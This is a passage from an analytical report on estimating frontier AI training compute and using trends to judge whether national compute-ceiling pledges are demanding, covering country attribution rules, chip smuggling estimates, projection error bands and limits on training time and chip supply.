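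An upper limit on most models is much less useful for fitting a trend than a figure for each, because it doesn't identify the exceptions, which are likely to be the largest models and so matter most. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models, suggested in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the limit. He also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI both keep pre-training older models. If so, several releases may come from one long run, and a list of release dates would overstate the number of runs.

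Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the early Opus 4 models, and his revision shows how fragile such figures are. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After the disclosure, he changed these guesses to about 450 billion and 60:

Before: 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After: 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

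Together, these two modest-looking changes cut the estimate to a quarter of its earlier value. He made a similar cut to his forecast for Anthropic's next large model, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Other readers focused more on what the disclosure means for arms control. One replied to backslashN that secret AI projects would be easier to run than the designers of a proposed pause had thought. Nesov was more cautious, because how easy they would be depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

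### How bad points affect the line

The date of the model with the wrong compute figure matters as much as the size of the error. The five models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 gave a growth factor of 4.4. If the figure for Grok 4, the latest model, is three times too high, the factor falls to 3.6. If it is three times too low, the factor rises to 5.3. Norland's ceiling stops being empty at 4.6, so an underestimate for Grok 4 alone could reverse the verdict on Norland's pledge. GPT-4 is near the middle of the period and has little influence on the slope, so even a 31-fold error in its figure would only move the growth factor to 4.3 or 4.5.

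In a real sample, with many more models, the greater danger is an error that grows over time. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, and that outsiders' estimates are correct for 2020 models but drift upward until they are three times too high for 2025 models. Over those five years, compute truly increases 1,024-fold, but the estimates increase 3,072-fold, or 5.0-fold a year, so the drift alone would account for the whole difference between fourfold and fivefold growth. The points could still lie close to a straight line, with a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

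The disclosure doesn't prove that the published rates contain such a drift. Few leading models from the past year have estimates, so few inflated Claude figures from 2026 can have entered the fits. A Claude model below 10^26 FLOP may also be too small to rank among the ten largest of its time, since Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 in 2025. Correcting its figure would then remove it from the frontier sample, with little effect on the slope. A greater worry is that outsiders may have made the same mistake with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which can't be checked from Anthropic's figures. Such mistakes would also affect forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold. Kumar and Manning extrapolated public trends to predict between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and overestimates close to that threshold would inflate the count.

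A careful assessor would therefore fit the line twice, once with all the models and once without those whose compute figures are speculative or inferred from test scores. If the two growth factors lead to different verdicts on a pledge, the assessor cannot tell from the data whether the pledge is empty. The assessor should also report the date after which most leading models have no figure, because the line is already a projection beyond that date.

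### What regulators already know

Some of the missing figures exist in government files. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Annex XI also requires providers to keep technical documentation of the compute and time used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, but the list gives no compute figures.

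American rules are less useful for this purpose. The 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, but they no longer have to. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under California's law, companies disclose evidence about risks and government bodies can check it. Developers have to know their models' compute to tell whether these rules apply, but the rules do not produce a yearly series of compute figures. A threshold of 10^26 would also miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

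A regulator could in principle fit the growth rate to confidential figures and publish only the result and its interval. Outside evaluators have worked under similar terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, but the evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and disclose whether those depended on redacted material. This arrangement is harder to defend in a dispute between states, because a government accused of making an empty pledge would have to accept a growth rate it could not check, perhaps from a rival country's regulator.

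The EU's figures also cover too little time to replace the public record. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a trend line fitted to little more than a year of data would have a very wide uncertainty interval. Joining the EU's figures to Epoch AI's series would create an artificial jump, because Epoch AI, unlike the EU, leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

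A more realistic use would be to check the latest public estimates. The Commission could state whether Epoch AI's figure for a model is within a factor of three of the provider's own, without revealing the provider's number. Companies could also allow this check voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and announces plans to let independent evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company. If those evaluators could also confirm the compute of each large training run, an assessor could test the line against recent points from at least one company.

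## Attributing training compute to a country

Even when a training run's compute is known exactly, it may be unclear which country to attribute it to, because the developer, the chips and the chips' owner may all be in different countries. An assessor needs a rule for attributing the compute, and can choose the country where the developer has its headquarters, where the chips are located, where the company that owns the chips is based, or where the company that uses them is based. Depending on the rule, some countries are either at the frontier or have no large training runs at all.

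Assigning compute by headquarters and assigning it by user usually lead to the same company, but the assessor counts different things. Under a headquarters rule, the assessor works from a list of finished models. Under a user rule, the assessor starts with the chips and uses rental contracts to trace who is using them, so the total also includes compute for experiments and for serving customers.

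### Gemini under the four rules

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is headquartered in London and belongs to an American company. Epoch AI's table of capability scores lists the Gemini models under the United Kingdom and the United States, in that order, so a program that kept only the first country would assign them all to Britain. Yet Epoch AI also reported that every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 had come from the United States, even though the accompanying data listed Gemini 3 Pro under both countries and gave it the highest score.

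The latest Gemini models have no published compute estimate, but Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, has one of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rules assign it as follows:

| Rule | Country | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | UK, US or both | The laboratory is in London and its parent company in California |
| Location of the chips | Unknown | Epoch AI's model tables have no column for the training site |
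| Owner of the chips | US | The laboratory presumably used its parent's chips |
| User of the chips | UK or US | The user was a London laboratory inside an American company |

Suppose the British government had pledged in early 2023 that no British training run would exceed 10^25 FLOP. By the end of that year, Gemini Ultra had been trained with five times that much compute. Whether it broke the pledge would have depended on whether it counted as British or American.

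Britain's trend line depends on the same choice. Two earlier DeepMind models, Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022), appear in the table under the United Kingdom alone, although Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. Models released after Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 are listed under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain would seem to have dropped out of frontier training after 2022 if an assessor counted only the entries listed under the United Kingdom alone, but to have kept up if joint entries were included.

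### By headquarters

The headquarters rule best suits a ceiling on what a country's developers may train, because a government can license, fine or close a company it regulates at home. It may also have some power over what the company does abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two legal grounds for jurisdiction over computing. The territorial principle covers what happens inside a state's borders, and the nationality principle covers what its citizens and companies do anywhere. The headquarters rule rests on the nationality principle. It is also the only one of the four rules with a long public record of individual training runs, since Epoch AI's database lists a developer and a country for each model.

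A government that wants to get around its own pledge could encourage its leading developer to move its headquarters, or to have a foreign subsidiary train and release its largest model, while the engineers and money stay where they are. Even without this, a headquarters is weak evidence of what a government controls. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but only one to Swiss territory. In Vietnam, local companies hold one position and the territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection alone establishes government control.

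### By location

Pledges about data centers, electricity or inspections fit a rule that attributes compute to the country where the hardware is located, because inspectors can visit a building and a government can cut off its power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers identified from public reports. It includes only systems on a single campus with at least 1 percent of the computing power of the leading system at the time. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the listed computing power and China 15 percent.

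The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues think the national distribution is still broadly representative. This is least certain for China, where secrecy about computing infrastructure is greater. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using similar data through July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

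Developers can get around a location rule by training abroad. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centers there and take the models home. A location rule would assign that training to Malaysia, even though a Chinese company designed and kept the models.

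Better tracking of chips would solve only part of this problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in location verification, which means methods for establishing where a chip is. These methods could reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was using a chip still in Malaysia.

### By owner and by user

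A pledge to buy chips or invest in computing capacity fits a rule that attributes compute to the country of the chips' owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is the main source of data on ownership. It starts from estimates of total chip sales, then divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centers. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's total. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

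When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* assigns them to the cloud company that rents them out, so it shows OpenAI and Anthropic owning almost none. This hardly affects the American total, because most of their suppliers are also American, but a country whose developers rent all their chips from foreign companies would be credited with none of them. A government could exploit this by having its companies lease chips or buy them through intermediaries. Megaspeed, the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, brought in $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of ultimate owners behind the company who may have ties to China.

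Much of the world's computing capacity outside the United States is located in one country but owned by companies from another. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. The figures suggest that about half of the investment would count toward the host country under a rule based on location but toward the United States under a rule based on the operator, although operators don't always own the chips.

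That estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, which made up 36 percent of the investment. The wording of their search, which was for "sovereign compute", including partnerships with large companies, may also have favored the big American cloud providers.

The user rule is the most relevant to a pledge about what a country's developers can do, but it has the least data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, none of them Chinese. It estimates that Google DeepMind had the use of 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

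The user named in a contract may also differ from the real one. In the Malaysian case, a subsidiary registered in Singapore had signed an earlier rental agreement, according to Tom's Hardware. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian company asked its Chinese client to register in Malaysia instead. An assessor who relied on the name in the contract would have assigned the same company's training first to Singapore and then to Malaysia. A workable user rule has to be based on the company that controls the subsidiary.

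### How far the national shares diverge

| What the estimate covers | Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | Location | 75% | 15% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | Location | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 | Location | 78% | No figure |
| Number of chips acquired since 2022 | Location | No figure | 18% |
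| Computing power owned at the end of 2025 | Owner | Over 70% | Just over 5% |

The American share hardly depends on the attribution rule, but China's varies by a factor of more than three. The 72 and 10 percent figures are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research that includes a database of chip imports. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, the step that mounts a processor together with its memory, so the researchers can use customs records to trace where the chips go next. The estimates also include the chips that China makes for itself.

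*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the figures of 78 and 18 percent. It wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, but the other shares it reports match the original. If China has 18 percent of the chips and 10 percent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. China's share would therefore be almost twice as large under a pledge that counted chips as under one that counted computing power.

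Customs records are accurate only if the declarations behind them are. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found this gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. Comparing the two countries' records can reveal shipments that only one side declared, but not shipments missing from both.

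Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China from two directions. The export-side estimate starts with indictments and press reports about chips that went missing or left their legal route. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, most of them from two cases. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that a quarter of diverted chips are detected. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

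On the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added chips that companies obtained without a dealer, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 chips.

Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Several cases appear on both lists, and both depend heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The largest uncertainty is the detection rate, which the researchers thought could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

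The median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. Chinese companies legally own just over 5 percent of the world's capacity. Adding the smuggled compute brings the total to about 8 percent, or between roughly 7 and 13 percent across the full interval. Smuggling could therefore explain much of the gap between the ownership and customs figures, although the two also cover different periods.

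Neither the ownership estimates nor the smuggling estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American export rules generally permit these rentals, so there are few indictments to count. The size of this gap is unknown, and it matters most under a rule that attributes compute to the user's country.

It is also unclear how to count chips in storage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate of all smuggling through 2025. Whether it belongs in China's total depends on whether the rule includes Hong Kong and chips that have not been switched on.

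A user rule can produce strange results. If it treated Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, as British, the United Kingdom would probably have had more computing capacity from that one laboratory than China had acquired legally. China's legal stock was around 1.2 million H100-equivalents, based on the 300,000 in the smuggling allegations being about a quarter of it.

### From chips to training runs

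None of these percentages is a share of frontier training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and R&D. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024 and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If OpenAI's pattern continued in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of its total compute.

The largest training run a country can attempt also depends on how its chips are divided among companies. Ten companies that each own 100,000 chips have as much computing capacity as one company that owns a million, but the single company can attempt a much larger run. China's capacity is spread over many developers with modest budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined.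 Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

Comparing individual models does not produce a stable national share either. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is 3 percent of its estimate for Grok 4 but 23 percent of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, and all three estimates are speculative. To set a baseline, an assessor needs data on a country's largest training runs over several years.

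Epoch AI's study of Chinese language models started from Epoch's full database, as of January 2025, rather than only its notable models, because Chinese models had less often met the criteria for notability. The researchers labeled a model Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in mainland China. They removed separately fine-tuned versions of existing models, which would have counted the same pre-training twice, and kept the models that ranked in the top ten of their group, Chinese or non-Chinese, at release. They then discarded everything except language models and models that combine language with other media. Ranking the models before this step excluded early language models that were still catching up with other kinds of AI. The final dataset had 49 Chinese models and 60 from elsewhere.

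### The growth rate for Chinese models

Since late 2021, the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year, compared with 4.8-fold for models from the rest of the world. The Chinese line has a kink in October 2021, while the other group's line is straight. Reasonable changes to the method narrow the difference but do not remove it:

| Method | Chinese models | Other models |
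|---|---|---|
| Top ten, preferred fit | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Largest model only | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Top ten, fit with the lowest BIC | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The fit with the lowest BIC lets the Chinese line jump in April 2021 before rising at the new rate. Epoch AI had decided in advance not to rely on small differences in BIC, and it chose the version without a jump based on the cross-validation test. The choice still matters for a three-year pledge, because Chinese training compute would grow 24-fold at 2.9x per year and 43-fold at 3.5x per year. A ceiling that allowed thirtyfold growth would require no slowdown at the lower rate, but it would at the higher one. At the other countries' rate of 4.8x per year, compute would grow 111-fold, so nearly any Chinese ceiling would appear to require a slowdown.

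An assessor should therefore use China's own rate for a Chinese pledge and report the verdict at both 2.9 and 3.5. A separate decision is whether the baseline should include the export controls that may have slowed China's growth. One advantage of the series over the chip data is that it follows companies, so a model belongs in it even if its developer trained it on smuggled chips or in a rented data center abroad.

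The snapshot is almost two years old, and estimates for later models leave the growth rate uncertain. Four prominent Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all have estimates between 4.0 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so they show almost no growth. Including Qwen3-Max makes the series appear to rise during 2025, but its estimate, about three times larger, is speculative.

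### Countries with too few large runs

Most countries have too few large models to establish a trend. The United Arab Emirates appears in Epoch AI's capability table mainly through the Falcon models. The largest, Falcon-180B, came out in September 2023 with 180 billion parameters. Its successor, Falcon 2 11B, came out in May 2024 with 11 billion. Unless the smaller model processed sixteen times as much text, it took less compute, and a line through the two points would slope downward. The decline would reflect a decision to build a small model and would be a poor forecast of what the country would do next. France has more entries, nearly all from Mistral AI, but the newer ones lack compute figures.

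In its study of China, Epoch AI required at least ten models for each segment of a trend line, a number it called somewhat arbitrary. Ten is also a sensible minimum for a national baseline. If a country has fewer models, an assessor could use the growth rate of a group of countries with similar budgets and access to chips, though others could dispute the choice of group.

Physical capacity offers a firmer limit. Suppose an invented country, Estmark, has one large data center with 10,000 H100 chips, and its developers have no contracts abroad. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, could reach:

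10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A promise to stay below 10^26 FLOP would require nothing of Estmark while it had no plans to expand its computing capacity or rent more. The calculation gives the most training compute Estmark could use, which may be far more than it would use. It can therefore show that a ceiling above that maximum is empty, but not that a ceiling below it is demanding. If neither a trend nor a physical limit shows whether a pledge is demanding, the assessor should leave it unrated.

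### Models that cross borders

Jointly developed models also need a rule for assigning their compute. Epoch AI's rule for China assigns a model to the country in full if any of its developers is Chinese. If every country applied that rule, a training run shared across countries would count once for each of them. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* instead divides each model's compute equally among the countries in its entry, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. Equal division prevents double counting, but it ignores who supplied the chips or did the work. It also depends on which countries each entry lists. StarCoder 2, a programming model from several organizations including the international BigCode collaboration, appears under the United States alone.

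Dividing a shared run's compute between countries would make a ceiling easy to evade. Two countries that had each promised to stay under 10^26 FLOP could share a run of 1.6 × 10^26 and report 8 × 10^25 apiece. The same could happen if a single company spread a run across data centers in two countries. This may become more common, since Pilz and colleagues expect limited power supplies to push companies toward training across several sites. The assessor should therefore count a shared run in full toward each country's ceiling. For a promise to expand compute, the assessor should divide the run according to the compute each country supplied, because counting it in full would let several governments fulfill their promises with the same model.

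A government that wanted a strict ceiling could go further and cover any run connected to the country by headquarters, location, ownership or use. A British ceiling would then include Gemini, and the training in Malaysia would count toward both Malaysia's and China's totals. Developers could no longer escape a ceiling just by moving their headquarters or renting compute abroad. The baseline would have to cover the same runs, which is difficult because the public record identifies individual runs only by their developers.

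## Projecting forward and drawing the uncertainty band

After deciding which training runs count as a country's own, an assessor can project them forward with one formula:

C(t) = C0 × g^t

C0 is the anchor model's training compute, g is the growth factor, and t is the number of years since the anchor model came out. The projection can be wrong for four reasons. The anchor's compute figure or the growth factor may be wrong. A particular run can land far from the trend line even if the line is right. Growth may also slow or stop, in which case the trend line no longer applies.

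### How large the errors are

Training compute for the ten largest models since 2018 grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.9. At those rates, compute grows by a factor of 47 to 118 in three years and 605 to 2,825 in five. A projection that uses the central rate of 4.2 could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of 1.6 after three years and 2.2 after five.

An error in the anchor doesn't grow with time, but it starts out larger. The table uses Epoch AI's confidence labels for compute estimates, and its scatter figure comes from the five models, GPT-3 to Grok 4, used to illustrate the fitting method.

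| Source of error | Off by a factor of, after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Scatter of a single run | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| "Confident" anchor | 3 | 3 |
| "Likely" anchor | 10 | 10 |
| "Speculative" anchor | 31 | 31 |

A thirtyfold error in the anchor outweighs the uncertainty in the growth factor at both horizons. Even a confident anchor estimate adds more uncertainty than the growth factor for about the first seven years.

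The errors are unlikely all to push in the same direction, so multiplying them together would exaggerate the total. If they are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, they combine like this:

total² = anchor² + growth² + scatter²

Each term is the base-10 logarithm of a factor in the table. With a confident anchor and a three-year horizon, the terms are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.33. They combine to 0.62, so the band extends a factor of 4.1 above and below the central projection. After five years the factor is 4.7. With a speculative anchor, the factor is 35 after three years and 37 after five, which makes the band too wide to distinguish an empty pledge from a drastic one.

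Grok 3 may be a better starting point for the projection than Grok 4, the obvious choice, because the estimate of Grok 4's training compute is speculative. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the figure high-precision, because it draws on the training time, the hardware and statements from xAI. Starting from the older model adds about five months to the projection, which loses very little accuracy compared with what the better estimate adds.

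An assessor can start the projection from the fitted line's value instead of a single model's compute. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so if ten estimates are each accurate to within a factor of ten, their average is accurate to within a factor of about two. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the estimates share. Starting from the line also avoids a bias toward record-breaking models, which often lie above the trend and would raise the whole projection.

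The years in the formula run from the anchor model's release, which comes before a government signs its pledge. A three-year pledge signed at the start of 2027 ends four and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. Over four and a half years, annual growth factors of 3.6 and 4.9 multiply compute by about 320 and 1,280, so the top of the range is four times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times over three years.

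### The trend and the next run

Published intervals for the growth factor describe how well analysts know the slope of the line. A ceiling applies to individual runs, and these scatter around the line however well anyone knows its slope. The usual formulas for a straight-line fit separate the two:

error in the line = k × s × √(1/n + d²/D)

error in a single run = k × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/D)

Here n is the number of models and s is their typical vertical distance from the line. The target date is d years after the models' average date, D is the sum of the squared distances between each model's date and that average, and k sets the width of the interval. For a 90 percent interval with the five example models, k is 2.35, s is 0.14 and D is 14.5. If the target is mid-2028, d is 5.5 and the error in the line is 0.50 on the base-10 log scale, a factor of 3.2. The error for a single run is 0.60,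 a factor of 4.0.

Now imagine 100 models with the same scatter and the same spread of dates:

| | Five models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor, 90% interval | 3.6 to 5.4 | 4.3 to 4.5 |
| Error in the line, mid-2028 | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| Error in a single run, mid-2028 | Factor of 4.0 | Factor of 1.8 |

More data makes the estimate of the trend line almost exact, but much of the uncertainty about the next training run remains. An assessor who used the interval for the growth factor as the uncertainty band would therefore make the band too narrow, and the error would get worse as the database grew.

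Real frontier models probably scatter more than the five in the example. Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in the same month of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used seven times as much training compute. Some of that gap may be estimation error, since Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

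Whether a ceiling holds also depends on the largest run in the whole period, because a single run can break it. A line fitted to the top ten models describes a typical member of that group, so the largest run will usually lie above it. The assessor should either fit the line to each year's largest runs or measure how far past record runs lay above the top-ten line and add that distance to the projection.

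### Why a national band is wider

In most countries with frontier developers, one or two companies set the national frontier. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's annual growth factor ran from 3 to 10, which compounds to between 27- and 1,000-fold growth over three years. The high end of this range is 37 times the low end, compared with 2.5 times for the top ten worldwide.

Part of the difference is statistical, because a single company releases few flagship models. The rest arises because individual decisions average out across a large group. If each developer has a 20 percent chance of releasing no frontier model in a given year, a country with one developer has the same chance of a year without one. With five independent developers, the chance falls to 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. The true figure is higher because real developers buy from the same chipmakers and often slow down together,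 but the world frontier is still much steadier than a national one.

Delays have a similar effect. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov mentions a large Anthropic pre-training run that had slipped to January 2027. At 4.2-fold growth a year, a six-month delay halves the compute a developer has reached on any given date. The world record may not change, because a competitor can set it instead. But if the delayed company were its country's only frontier developer, the national figure would be half what the trend predicted.

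Under a rule that counts chips by location, one data center can determine a country's baseline. Epoch AI's data on large data centers list plans for the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. At 40 percent utilization, a 100-day run on the whole site could use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the first size and 7 × 10^27 at the second. A projection for early 2028 therefore changes eightfold depending on whether the expansion opens on time, and a growth rate fitted to Emirati models would not show this.

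An assessor can narrow a country's uncertainty band by assuming that its developers will keep pace with the world frontier. This replaces a company's imprecise growth factor with the frontier's, which is better measured. However, the assessor needs separate evidence for that assumption, and the band must still include the scatter of individual training runs.

### Building the projection from its inputs

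A straight line treats training compute as something that grows by itself. In fact developers have increased it by buying more chips, using faster chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth rate to each of these for frontier models since 2018:

| Input | Growth factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
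| Length of training | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| All three combined | 4.27 | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives only 3.6, because different models are missing different figures. The combined rate uses only models for which Epoch AI had all three figures, and it agrees well with the direct fit. Utilization may have added a little more, growing about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for just 22 models and left utilization out.

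Breaking the trend down into its inputs lets the assessor ask how long each one can keep growing, though it doesn't make the projection more precise. The answer is fairly clear for the length of training.

### The limit on training time

A developer that trains for longer gets more operations out of the same chips. But a long run has to start early, with older chips and older methods. Suppose the finish date is fixed and the run lasts L years. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the useful result is proportional to

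L × e^(−rL)

which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times more chip performance each year. This gives r = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would lose to one that started later.

The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to the same analysis, which used 38 models. If that trend continues, training time would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit could be from 6 to 14 months. It depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI put at twofold to sixfold a year. At sixfold, the formula gives a limit of less than six months. Anthropic attributes the modest compute of its 2026 models to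 rapid algorithmic progress, so the true limit may be at the short end.

If training time stops growing and no other source of growth replaces it, the annual growth factor for training compute falls from 4.2 to about 2.7 for frontier models of all kinds, and from 5 to about 3.6 for leading language models. At 2.7-fold a year, compute grows about 20-fold over three years, less than half the 47-fold increase at the bottom of the straight-line band.

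Developers can postpone this by buying chips faster or spreading a run across several sites. Epoch AI also thinks they could add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for starting later. If Nesov is right that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training their older models, it is no longer obvious when one run ends and the next begins.

Another Epoch AI analysis, the model-count forecast discussed below, projects much slower growth in training time. It starts from about 100 days, the length of the GPT-4 and Grok 3 runs, and assumes median growth of 13 percent a year because competition pushes companies to release models often. At that rate, runs would take years to reach the nine-month limit, but their increasing length would add very little to compute growth in the meantime. Both analyses imply that an assessor shouldn't count on training time growing at its old rate for another three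 years.

### The supply of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing that were not statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet booked sales of its new Rubin chips, so the data may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is a strong sign against a slowdown.

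The largest developers can outgrow the total supply as long as other users still have a large share of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Starting from 20 percent, the two companies' share after t years would be

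share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The companies' share of the world total doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that, the companies can grow only slightly faster than the world total.

Newer data bring that date closer. World capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research. At that rate, rather than 3-fold, the two companies would use 73 percent of the world's capacity after three years and all of it during the fourth. That would happen in 2029, before a three-year pledge signed in 2027 expired.

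Developers could also enlarge a training run by using more of the compute they already have. Final training runs probably used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so the company could in theory give one run four times as much without acquiring more chips. It could do this only once, and it would have to take the chips away from customers and experiments.

Plans for individual data centers give a more concrete projection. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for two very large sites to estimate how much compute a training run could use if it occupied the whole site, assuming 10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent and 40 percent utilization. It compares each estimate with the trend from Grok 4, extended at 4.2-fold a year to the date when the run would end.

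| Site and planned date | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) | Trend | 8.6-month run (FLOP) | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, July 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 9.9 × 10^27 | 5.7 × 10^27 |
| Meta Hyperion, January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^28 | 4.9 × 10^28 |

Colossus 2 is large enough to keep training compute on the trend into early 2027. Hyperion, the largest site in the data for the start of 2028, falls short of the trend by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Growth may not slow, because a run could use several sites, and computing with shorter 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed. But no company is likely to devote a whole site to one run for most of a year, and data centers often open late. The trend can continue through 2028 only if developers do more than fill the largest planned site.

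### The supply of money

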